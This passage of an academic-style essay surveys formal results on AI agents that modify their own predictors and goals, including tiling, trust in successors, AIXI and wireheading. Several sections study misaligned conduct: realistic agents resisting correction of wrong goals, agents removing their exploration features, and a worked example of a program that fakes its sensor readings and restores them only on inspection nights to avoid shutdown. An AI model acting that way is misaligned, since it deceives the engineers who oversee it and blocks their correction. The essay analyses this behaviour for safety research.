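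Gallow also chooses goals at random, but he reaches a less favourable result. His agent, Sia, assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out. Each number is chosen independently, has the same expected value, and is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount. Gallow proves that, in any one-off decision, including one about cognitive enhancement, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

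When Sia has three or more options, and the random numbers follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually middling. An act that is certain to lead to one world is more likely to be very good or very bad, and Sia chooses whichever act is best. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow suspects that this bias works against cognitive enhancement, since Sia cannot tell beforehand what she will choose once she is cleverer.

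Gallow concedes that an agent with a random goal would favour some things on Bostrom's list or close to it. Sia tends to preserve her desires and, when she faces a series of decisions, to choose acts that leave her more choices later. But plans that keep more choices open are also less predictable. In an online comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias towards predictability would be stronger in a particular decision.

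These results are compatible with Good's theorem. The result about one-off decisions treats cognitive enhancement as a single act with fixed consequences and no later choice. An agent like the dam program benefits from learning because its later choice depends on what it has learned.

The other reason is that Gallow's worlds include everything, even which act Sia chose. Tarsney assumes that an agent that learns something and ignores it can get the same lottery over outcomes as one that never learned it. If outcomes include whether the agent learned something, the two lotteries differ, and an agent might care about the difference. Sia might prefer not to know the future. Gallow defends describing outcomes this way by arguing that real agents face decisions with all their consequences included. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations, and a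 model should not rule that out.

Gallow's objection therefore applies to knowledge as well as power, if the question is what an agent with a random goal would pursue. It does not affect the theorem about free information, which concerns agents that put no value on knowing or not knowing for its own sake. The dam program is such an agent, because its utilities depend only on the town and the reservoir. Gallow also assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it reasonable to expect that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any one other desire. When something is known about an agent's goals, it is better to ask whether those goals give it a reason to avoid knowledge.

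### What competence requires

A different kind of theorem starts from what an agent can do, without assuming anything about what it wants. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment. More precisely, anyone who knows the agent's policy can use it to estimate the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

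An agent's behaviour can reveal a probability. Suppose that the dam's gate sometimes sticks, and the agent must bring about one of two results, choosing which with its first move. Either the gate sticks at most k times in the next hundred attempts, or it sticks more than k times. A competent agent will choose the more likely result, so an observer can vary k and see where the agent switches. If it switches at around 30, the gate sticks on about 30 per cent of attempts, and the agent has behaved as if it knew this.

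The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and has a limited failure rate across all goals up to a certain length. The theorem does not cover agents that are good only at goals they can achieve in one step, because their behaviour can reveal almost nothing about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

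An agent can satisfy the theorem without having a separate world model that it could protect or edit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers very different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

The theorem also does not establish whether the agent wants to keep its whole world model, because a reason to do so has to come from the agent's own goals. The theorem implies that an agent cannot lose the model and stay competent at the whole range of goals, but the agent may not care about the whole range. If the dam program has learned to perform a thousand tasks but wants only a dry town, it could forget the tasks that don't help keep the town dry and lose nothing by its own standards.

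### Goals that give no reason to know

Some goals take too little time for an agent to benefit from improving its world model. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance her cognition would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. She does need to know where the shop is, so she has a reason to keep her world model until the milk arrives. After that, she has no reason to keep it or damage it.

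An agent with a limited goal can still have reasons to learn after it seems to have met that goal, as long as some decision depends on something it does not know. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking, and may acquire more resources to check with. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, even a tiny gain is reason to continue.

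Other goals make knowledge or intelligence bad in itself. Bostrom remarks that a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not remain intelligent for very long. Such an agent could follow every other step of the standard argument correctly. It would foresee that wrecking its predictor would leave it stupid, judge this by its present goals, and go ahead. If the desire were not urgent, and the agent instead wanted to spend as much of the future as possible being stupid, it might first use its intelligence to make sure that nobody could repair it.

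The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible. An agent with this goal counts the memory and electricity its predictor uses as a loss, so it would keep the predictor only if the forecasts saved more resources than the predictor used.

Finally, the best action may be the same whatever the facts are. Suppose there is an action a* such that

u(a*, s) ≥ u(a, s) for every action a and every state s.

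Then no information is worth anything to the agent, just as the message from upstream was worth nothing to the dam program. If a dam program's only goal was to keep its gates open tonight, and nothing could stop it, a perfect rain forecast would be no more useful to it than a random number. It would delete its forecasting code if it had any other use for the space.

This case is less common than it looks, because a goal that is simple to state can be hard to achieve. If the program's goal is to keep the gates open for the next fifty years, it has to consider rust, power cuts and engineers who want to close them. The rain forecast matters again, since the engineers might come if there is a flood.

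## How an agent judges a change to its own predictor

An agent whose goals give it a reason to predict well still has to tell improvements to its predictor from damage. It must forecast how it would perform with a different predictor, and it can only make that forecast with its current one.

Suppose the dam program can install a new forecasting routine that outputs either "storm" or "dry". Once installed, the routine takes charge, and the program will release water on "storm" and hold it on "dry". Let r be the program's present estimate of the chance that the routine is right, whatever the weather. The program gives a storm a 60 per cent chance, so installing the routine is worth

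0.6 × 0.8r + 0.4 × [r + 0.8(1 − r)] = 0.32 + 0.56r.

Keeping the old routine and releasing water is worth 0.8. The program should therefore install the new routine only if r exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

But the program gets r from its old predictor. If the new routine is right 95 per cent of the time and the program puts r at 80 per cent, it will reject a real improvement. If it overestimates r instead, it will install a worse routine, even though it reasoned correctly from what it believed.

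It also matters whether the program obeys the routine or treats its output as evidence alongside its own judgement. With r at 0.8, obeying the routine is worth only 0.768. If the program treats the output as evidence, "dry" lowers its probability for a storm to about 27 per cent, so it releases the water anyway and loses nothing. Good's theorem applies to an agent that can ignore a new source after consulting it, and an agent that hands its decisions over to the source gives up that option.

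### Three ways to value a self-modification

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Real agents have fewer options, so a guarantee that holds in the model also holds for them.

The agent values an action by the utility it expects at the next step plus the discounted value V of everything afterwards:

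Q(history, action) = E[u(new history) + γ · V(new history)].

This formula is ambiguous for an agent that can change itself. The utility function u could be the agent's current one or its future one, and V depends on which policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

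| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it assumes for later | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its new goal |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent acts optimally if, at every step, it installs a utility function that always returns 1. The agent then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. The proof holds whatever else the agent does in the world, so a hedonistic dam program could flood the town while making the change. Afterwards, every outcome is equally good by its new utility function, so it has no use for forecasts, except perhaps to stop someone from restoring the old function.

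The ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent. Suppose an ignorant program that controls a dam considers releasing water tonight and deleting its own forecasting code. It values tomorrow as if it would still have the code, so the deletion doesn't lower the plan's value. The program gives no value to the deletion itself, but it would delete the code to gain a little disk space.

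The theorem for the realistic agent starts from an initial policy π₁ that is optimal by the realistic measure. Let πₜ be whatever policy the agent has given itself by step t, and let h be any history that it reaches through its own choices. Then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ uses the original utility function. In other words, the modified agent chooses as well, by the original goal, as the original agent would have chosen in its place.

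The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy still chooses optimally and considers installing a successor that would choose badly after some observation e. Because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability, installing that successor is worth strictly less than installing the original policy, so an optimal policy will not do it. Any successor it does install must therefore also choose optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice of successor.

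This rules out harmful changes but still allows useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the same choices faster. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is true even of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, but not situations that the agent never expects to reach, where a successor may act badly. It also does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with its own observations.

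### Why the theorem protects a predictor only indirectly

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent cannot change its beliefs. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals keep some integrity. It does little harm in a study of goals, but using it to study predictors means assuming part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

The theorem still helps, because a change to the predictor matters only by changing what the agent does next. In the model, the edit from 60 to 1 can count as a switch to a policy of holding the water, which a realistic program rejects. So the theorem supports the claim that an agent would protect its predictor against deliberate changes whose effects the agent foresees.

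It does not support the claim about improvement. The agent in the model has unlimited computing power and already picks the best action for every history by its own beliefs. A new predictor that works from the same history can only change which actions the agent picks, and the agent will rate the new choices as no better than its own. A predictor would be worth installing only if it provided observations or computation that the agent lacks.

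The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy each modification would install. Everitt and colleagues identify this as the next assumption to relax. For predictors, it fails in the most important cases. If the dam program could work out every forecast a better routine would make, it would already have those forecasts and would not need the routine.

### How a weaker predictor can defer to a stronger one

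An agent therefore needs grounds for trusting forecasts it cannot produce itself. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what it takes to defer to an expert. They count any source of probabilities as an expert, including a person or a body of evidence.

Skyrms's condition M, which philosophers call *Reflection*, is one rule for deferring to an expert, such as a new predictor. An agent that follows it adopts a set of probabilities when it supposes that they are the expert's. Dorst and colleagues object that the rule fails for a *modest* expert, meaning one that is uncertain what its own probabilities are. Suppose the new predictor's probabilities are P, and P gives only a 0.7 chance that the predictor's probabilities are P. An agent that supposes the predictor's probabilities are P must give that claim a probability of 1, so it cannot also adopt the predictor's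 0.7. A predictor that cannot read its own state perfectly is modest, so no agent that follows Reflection could defer to it.

Under a popular repair, *New Reflection*, the agent adopts the probabilities that the expert would have if it learned what its own probabilities were. Some terrible experts pass this test. Suppose the agent thinks a storm and a dry night equally likely, and knows that a routine will give dry weather a probability of 0.8 if a storm is coming, and a storm a probability of 0.8 if the night will be dry. The routine passes because it could infer the weather correctly if it learned which forecast it had made. But the routine has not learned this, and an agent that lets it choose sides in an even-money bet on the weather will lose every time.

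Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions, which they call *Value*. Let π be the agent's present probabilities, and let S be the strategy of taking whichever option the expert's probabilities recommend. The agent defers to the expert if, in every decision,

E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O) for every available option O.

When the dam program considered the new routine, it made this comparison for a single decision. The routine is valuable only if it does at least as well as the current one in every decision.

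A modest predictor can pass. Suppose the agent again thinks a storm and dry weather equally likely, but the routine will assign probability 0.9 to a storm if one is coming and 0.8 to dry weather if not. The routine is modest because it leaves some chance that the weather is different, and therefore that its own forecast is different too. But its forecast is closer to the truth than the agent's in both cases, so the agent should prefer to let the routine decide.

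Nobody can check every decision, so Dorst and colleagues look for a condition on the probabilities themselves. They call it *Total Trust*. For every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

If the dam program learns only that the new routine expects at least 50 millimetres of rain, it should expect at least 50 millimetres too.

Total Trust and Value are equivalent. To show that Value implies Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails, so that when the agent learns the expert's estimate of X is at least t, its own estimate is still below t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed payment just under t. The expert will choose X when its estimate is at least t, but in those cases the agent would prefer the payment. The agent therefore expects to do better by always taking the payment than by letting the expert choose, so Value fails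 too.

The condition has to cover quantities, because trust about yes-or-no claims is not enough. Dorst and colleagues found an agent that trusts an expert about the probability of every claim, and even about every conditional probability, but should not let it decide. The agent gives three possible worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert will accept the bet whichever of its possible opinions it turns out to have, but the agent expects

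0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26.

An agent that tests a new predictor one claim at a time could miss a fault like this, which appears only when the stakes are uneven.

Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates of all quantities to be at least as accurate as one's own, by any reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues proved this for measures that score each estimate separately, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result to measures that score all estimates together. An agent can therefore compare predictors by accuracy alone and get an answer that holds for every decision. If it switches to a predictor that fails this test, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by offering it one choice before the switch and another after, even though the agent can refuse either.

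The dam program can trust the new routine on some questions and not on others. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Even where deference is justified, it may not be the best way to use a better predictor. In an example from *Local Trust*, a forecaster named Alice is clearly better than we are, but when we learn that her forecast is 75 per cent, our best estimate is 70, because our old opinion still contains some information. An agent with room for both predictors therefore has a reason to keep the old one running.

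### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Total Trust describes what it means to trust a predictor but gives no reason to trust one. The strongest reason would be a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites itself, makes a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility.

An agent *tiles* if it builds successors like itself, which build others in turn. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) says a property tiles if agents that have it will never remove it when they modify themselves. He regards this as a question about when one mind can trust another, since an agent that trusts itself has no reason to remove its own parts.

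Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Let T be such an agent's system of axioms and rules, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Now it considers building a successor that uses T in the same way. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. It needs a general assurance that whatever T proves is true, so it wants T to prove

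□φ → φ

for every claim φ about safety.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, implies that a consistent formal system T cannot prove that all its own proofs about safety are correct. If T proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if T can prove it, then T also proves φ. If T proved this for every claim about safety, it would therefore prove every such claim, including that flooding the town is safe.

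The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and reason within T. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then φ". T also proves that it proves L, because proofs in T can be checked within T. T therefore proves φ, and by the supposition φ is true. This shows that if T proves L, then φ, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves φ.

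An agent can often prove that a formal system weaker than its own is reliable, so it could build a successor that reasons with fewer axioms. That successor could trust only a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. If the agent required a proof of reliability, it could not approve even an exact copy of itself, let alone a better reasoner. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the *Löbian obstacle*.

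One way around this problem is a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that lets a program predict the output of any program, including itself. Demski objects that this makes trust too easy, because an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do doesn't need to trust it. Also, no real computer could run a reflective oracle.

Another approach is to require less than certainty. Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks results about probability can be strong enough. The leading framework is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to prove or refute, and revises them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it trusts its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it supposes that it will give a claim φ a probability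 above p on some later day, then on that supposition it already gives φ a probability of at least p, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

This has the same form as Total Trust, applied to single claims. It shows that a reasoner can trust a better-informed version of itself without simulating it and without running into Löb's theorem. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, not on any particular day. It also applies only to a later self that is the same program with more time to think, not a rewritten one. For agents that make decisions by logical induction, Demski reports only a limited tiling result. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he now supervises work on when one inductor should trust a different one.

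### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

A realistic agent judges every change by its present goal and beliefs. It has a reason to repair a poor predictor, because it can believe that a different one would be more accurate and so serve that goal better. Adopting a different goal would almost always be a loss when judged by the present one, so the agent has a reason to keep even a wrong goal.

Everitt and colleagues accept that realistic agents have a drawback. If the designers specified the wrong utility function and want to change it, the agent will resist. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

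In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky drew a related contrast between wrong beliefs and wrong goals, though he was writing about how learning systems get corrected, not what they choose. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which observations expose, but nothing comparable happens to a wrong goal. If the dam program thinks storms come on one night in twenty and they come on twelve in twenty, its records will show the error. But if it cares about a full reservoir and not about the town, it can predict every flood perfectly and never observe anything that counts against its goal.

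The contrast is real, but it is less sharp than it first appears, because beliefs also resist replacement. The usual measures of accuracy have the property that every set of probabilities expects itself to be more accurate than any other particular set. Take the squared difference between a forecast and the truth. The dam program gives a storm a probability of 0.6, so it expects its own forecast to have an error of

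0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A program that forecasts 0.6 expects a forecast of 0.3 to have an error of 0.33, and it expects every other number to do worse than 0.6. If it knows only that a rival routine will output 0.3 tonight, it will prefer its own forecast, just as it prefers its own goal. It has a reason to switch only if it does not know what the rival will output and believes that the output will follow the facts. An agent that is confident in a poor predictor sees no reason to repair it.

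An agent's observations also correct only the predictions it tests. *AIXI*, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward. It learns to predict the results of its actions. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI explores too little and can keep the bias of its starting beliefs indefinitely, and that some starting beliefs make it behave very badly. Suppose the dam program starts with the false belief that the east gate will break if opened more than halfway. It never opens the gate that far, so it never discovers the error.

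Designers can make an agent explore, for example by having it act at random now and then. Everitt and colleagues point out that this usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may remove the feature. Because that estimate depends on the agent's current predictor, a flawed predictor can lead the agent to remove the process that could have corrected it.

Some goals do respond to evidence. If the dam program's goal is to do what the town's engineers want, and it is unsure what they want, then an instruction from them is evidence about its goal, and the program has the same reasons to use it as any other evidence. It would still resist any attempt to remove that goal.

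### Agents that cannot see themselves as breakable

Unlike the agent discussed so far, AIXI does not know that its actions can alter it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as an agent that, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, believes that it acts on its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

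Everitt and colleagues note that agents with this view of the world are typically ignorant. If AIXI controlled a rover, it could learn that low rewards tend to follow collisions with rocks. But it could not represent the possibility that a collision would change how it calculates its next move, or learn this from a crash that destroyed its predictor.

An obvious remedy is to have the agent treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called *joint AIXI*, which uses a single probability distribution for the whole sequence of actions and observations. They find that, even with working hardware, joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations falls towards zero as the run gets longer, while ordinary AIXI's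 probability for the same run never falls below some fixed positive number.

Those sequences are a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever pick those actions itself. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments. The underlying problem is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses need not include the process that produces its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point and treats joint AIXI as an illustration of the difficulty, not a proposed solution.

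Wyeth and Hutter view *reflective AIXI* more favorably. It uses a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. *Self-AIXI*, another design, is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, and plans one step at a time. Both agents can have beliefs about themselves, but reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

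### How small errors of choice build up

An agent can understand that it is breakable and still choose slightly badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take the realistic agent from Everitt and colleagues' model and make it imperfect. An *ε-optimizer* chooses actions, including modifications, whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best available. They measure the damage at step t by comparing what the modified agent can expect from then on with what the original policy could expect in the same situation. On average, the loss is at most

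min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term grows exponentially with t, and the second is the most utility that can be lost. Some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound.

The growth comes from discounting. At the start, the agent multiplies a loss L that begins at step t by γ^(t−1). It tolerates any mistake whose discounted loss is below ε, so it may accept a modification that will lose up to ε / γ^(t−1), measured at step t. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a perfect future is worth 100, and ε is 0.01.

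| Step | Largest average loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 230 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 1 |
| 688 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 |

If each step is a night at the dam, a program that starts with an error of one part in ten thousand could become worthless in about two and a half years. With γ at 0.9, this could happen in 67 nights, because an agent that discounts the future more heavily cares less about what it will become. If the same agent could not modify itself, it would never be more than ε from the best.

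These limits apply to the average, and a rare case can be much worse. With γ at 0.99, the dam program could accept a change that ruins it completely after an observation that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of occurring, because the expected loss is only 0.01. For instance, it might delete the part of its predictor that recognizes a once-in-a-century flood.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that optimize perfectly with imperfect knowledge. If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, it loses at most

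2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

Neither expression contains t. The agent keeps doing what is best according to its slightly wrong beliefs, and never chooses a modification that looks worse according to them. The same holds for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

A loss that does not grow can still be large. With γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.001 in the agent's probabilities, the bound on the loss is about 18 out of 100. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 99.5, and the true worst-case loss is at least half the bound. In the worst case, a one per cent error in the world model can therefore do more harm on the first night than a comparable error in the agent's choices does in two years.

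The result about knowledge is also narrower than it sounds, because Tětek and colleagues keep the assumption that modifications never affect beliefs. Their agent's world model has a permanent flaw that modifications cannot make worse. The agent can be wrong about what it will observe, but it always knows which policy a modification will install. Their result therefore does not cover an agent that misjudges what an edit will do to its own predictor.

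Their bounds describe the worst case, and a typical agent might decline less. They also ask whether knowing that it is imperfect would make an agent more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent would reason about its errors with the same faculties that produce them.

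## Goals about signals or beliefs instead of the world

An agent whose goal is about a signal or a belief will falsify its own forecasts if doing so serves that goal, even if it foresees the effects of every change to itself, judges them by its present goal, and chooses without error. Suppose the dam program's goal is to make the chance of a storm in its forecast file as low as possible, so that its utility is 1 minus the number in the file. With the forecast at 60 per cent, its utility is 0.4. If it changes the forecast to 0, its utility rises to 1, the highest possible value. The same edit was a mistake for the program whose goal was to keep the town dry.

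A goal about the world and a goal about a signal can produce very similar behavior. One version of Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning games, and another has the goal of a high count in its register of wins. The two behave alike as long as winning is the only way to raise the count. The second behaves differently once it learns to write to its own memory, because it can then raise the count without winning. An observer who has seen only honest play cannot tell which goal a robot has.

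In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says that the robot that wants to win would use error detection and store copies of its data in several places. It would also defend itself against intruders and learn to detect deception. The robot that wants a high count has reason to take the same precautions with its register, but it would take them to stop anyone from restoring the true number.

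### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study what variants of AIXI would do with the delusion box, the device described earlier that alters an agent's observations before they reach it. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent can send it a new program along with an ordinary action. The world outside the box cannot read or react to the program. The agent does not know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored until it is as confident as it needs to be that the box exists.

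They compare four agents, which plan in the same way but want different things.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward reading | Sets the reading to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
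| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use of it |

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It can write a program that replaces the reward with 1 and passes on everything else. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it does not use the box. Ring and Orseau make the case for honesty as strong as possible. They suppose that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and an honest agent gets the full reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is still better when

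P > P · r + (1 − P), which means P > 1/(2 − r).

With r at 0.8, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the box is there. Ring and Orseau note that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not prevent this, because using the box raises the agent's expected utility.

The *goal-seeking agent* can achieve its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the utility it receives. That utility depends only on the agent's observations, so the agent does not value any state of the world. Suppose achieving the goal honestly would take ten steps, but the box could produce the required observations in three. The agent should then use the box if its confidence in the box, P, exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. This threshold falls as the honest route gets longer.

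The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each mistake. It begins with a large set of possible environments, each with a prior weight, and every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Learning an environment of weight w therefore takes about −log₂ w mistakes. If all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−10) and the true environment has a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent could discover its box after about ten mistakes, while learning the world outside could take about a thousand. Once the agent believes it has a box, it programs the box to output something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that output perfectly.

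The *knowledge-seeking agent* starts from the same set of possible environments, but its goal is to rule out as much of their total weight as possible by some distant future step. It therefore looks for observations it cannot predict. The box does not provide these, because the agent wrote the program that produces its output. Every environment with a box would produce the same made-up sequence, so seeing that sequence does not rule any of them out. To learn which one it is in, the agent has to observe the world outside the box.

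These results vary in rigor. Ring and Orseau call them "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The inequalities for the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents are close to proofs, assuming the agent has found the box. The case for the prediction-seeking agent combines a known bound on errors with an informal step about what the agent will do next. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an idealized version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and shows only that this version will not consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave the same way in the long run.

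They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialized. Designers want agents for many different tasks, and an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake will not necessarily be good at running a dam.

### Why a wireheading agent may need its predictor

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to corrupt only its reward, leaving its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. It may need both to protect the box if something could interfere with it.

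To study this, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They also introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. The better this agent understands its surroundings, the better it can avoid things that would change its code.

Ring and Orseau then consider a simple case where the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a "simpleton" that always makes the box output 0. The intact agent sets its reward to 1 at every step, and the simpleton gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. The reinforcement-learning agent and the survival agent will behave identically if both plan with full knowledge of the environment. Ring and Orseau argue that real reward-seeking agents with access to such a box could also become survival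 agents under reasonable circumstances.

The dam program can illustrate how much prediction is worth to such an agent. Let a sensor rate each night on the scale used so far. The program wants high readings, and it has found a way to fix the sensor at 1. On one night in ten, chosen at random, an engineer checks the sensor. If it is fixed, the engineer shuts the program down, and it gets 0 that night and ever after. With γ at 0.99, the plan of fixing the sensor and hoping for the best has a value V that satisfies

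V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.99V),

so V is about 8. Leaving the sensor alone and releasing water every night is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.99), or 80. A program that cannot foresee inspections should therefore be honest. But if it can foresee them, it can restore the sensor on those nights, release some water and get 0.8, and collect 1 on all the others. That averages 0.98 a night and is worth 98 in total.

The program thus has a strong reason to keep the part of its predictor that deals with engineers, and that part also makes the deception worthwhile. The rest of the predictor matters much less to it. When storms come on 60 per cent of nights, a perfect rain forecast is worth 0.08 a night to an honest program, as worked out earlier. It is worth only 0.008 to the deceptive program, which can use it only on inspection nights.

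This supports the main argument to some extent, since an agent can fail its first premise and still protect most of its predictor. But the agent must face some threat. If nobody could ever take the fixed sensor away, the program would have no more use for forecasts than an agent whose best action doesn't depend on the facts. Avoiding threats can also limit learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough of these deletions, the agent never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action had become safe.

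The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a worse position because they have to replace what they see. A goal-seeking agent in danger might look for a safe place before turning on the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might also decide that achieving its goal without the box is safer. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice. It only wants to predict correctly, but it needs information to survive, and every surprising observation is likely to mean a wrong prediction.

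How much wireheading damages a predictor therefore depends on which inputs the predictor shares with the reward signal. If both depend on the same camera, an agent that covers the lens to improve its reward also blinds its predictor, so it has a reason not to. If they use separate cameras, the agent can cover the reward camera without harming its predictor, so it is more likely to wirehead.

### Putting the goal in the model

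Designers could try to stop wireheading by placing the reward device inside the agent and having the device punish any attempt at tampering. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent told to get high output from such a device will still be motivated to take control of it. They find it more promising to have the agent predict the outcome of each plan and use the current device to score the prediction. Because the device has not yet been hacked, it gives a low score to the plan of hacking it. Daniel Dewey, who proposed such agents in 2011, called them *observation-utility maximizers*.

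This protects the device that does the scoring, but not the information it scores. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent already judges every plan by one fixed utility function, yet it still uses the delusion box because that function depends only on the agent's observations, whether or not they are accurate.

A utility function that also depends on the agent's actions can do better, since using the box is an action. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. This function gives a reward only if the policy would produce the observed history of actions and observations. But it has little practical use, because anyone who could write it down could program the policy directly.

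Hibbard's remedy is the *model-based utility function*, which assigns utility to the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. The dam program's model has a variable for the water level, and the gauge reading is only evidence about that variable. If the program tapes over the gauge, its model will include the tape, and the modelled water will be as high as before. So a program whose utility depends on the modelled water level gains nothing from the tape. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) still presents this as the way to avoid self-delusion.

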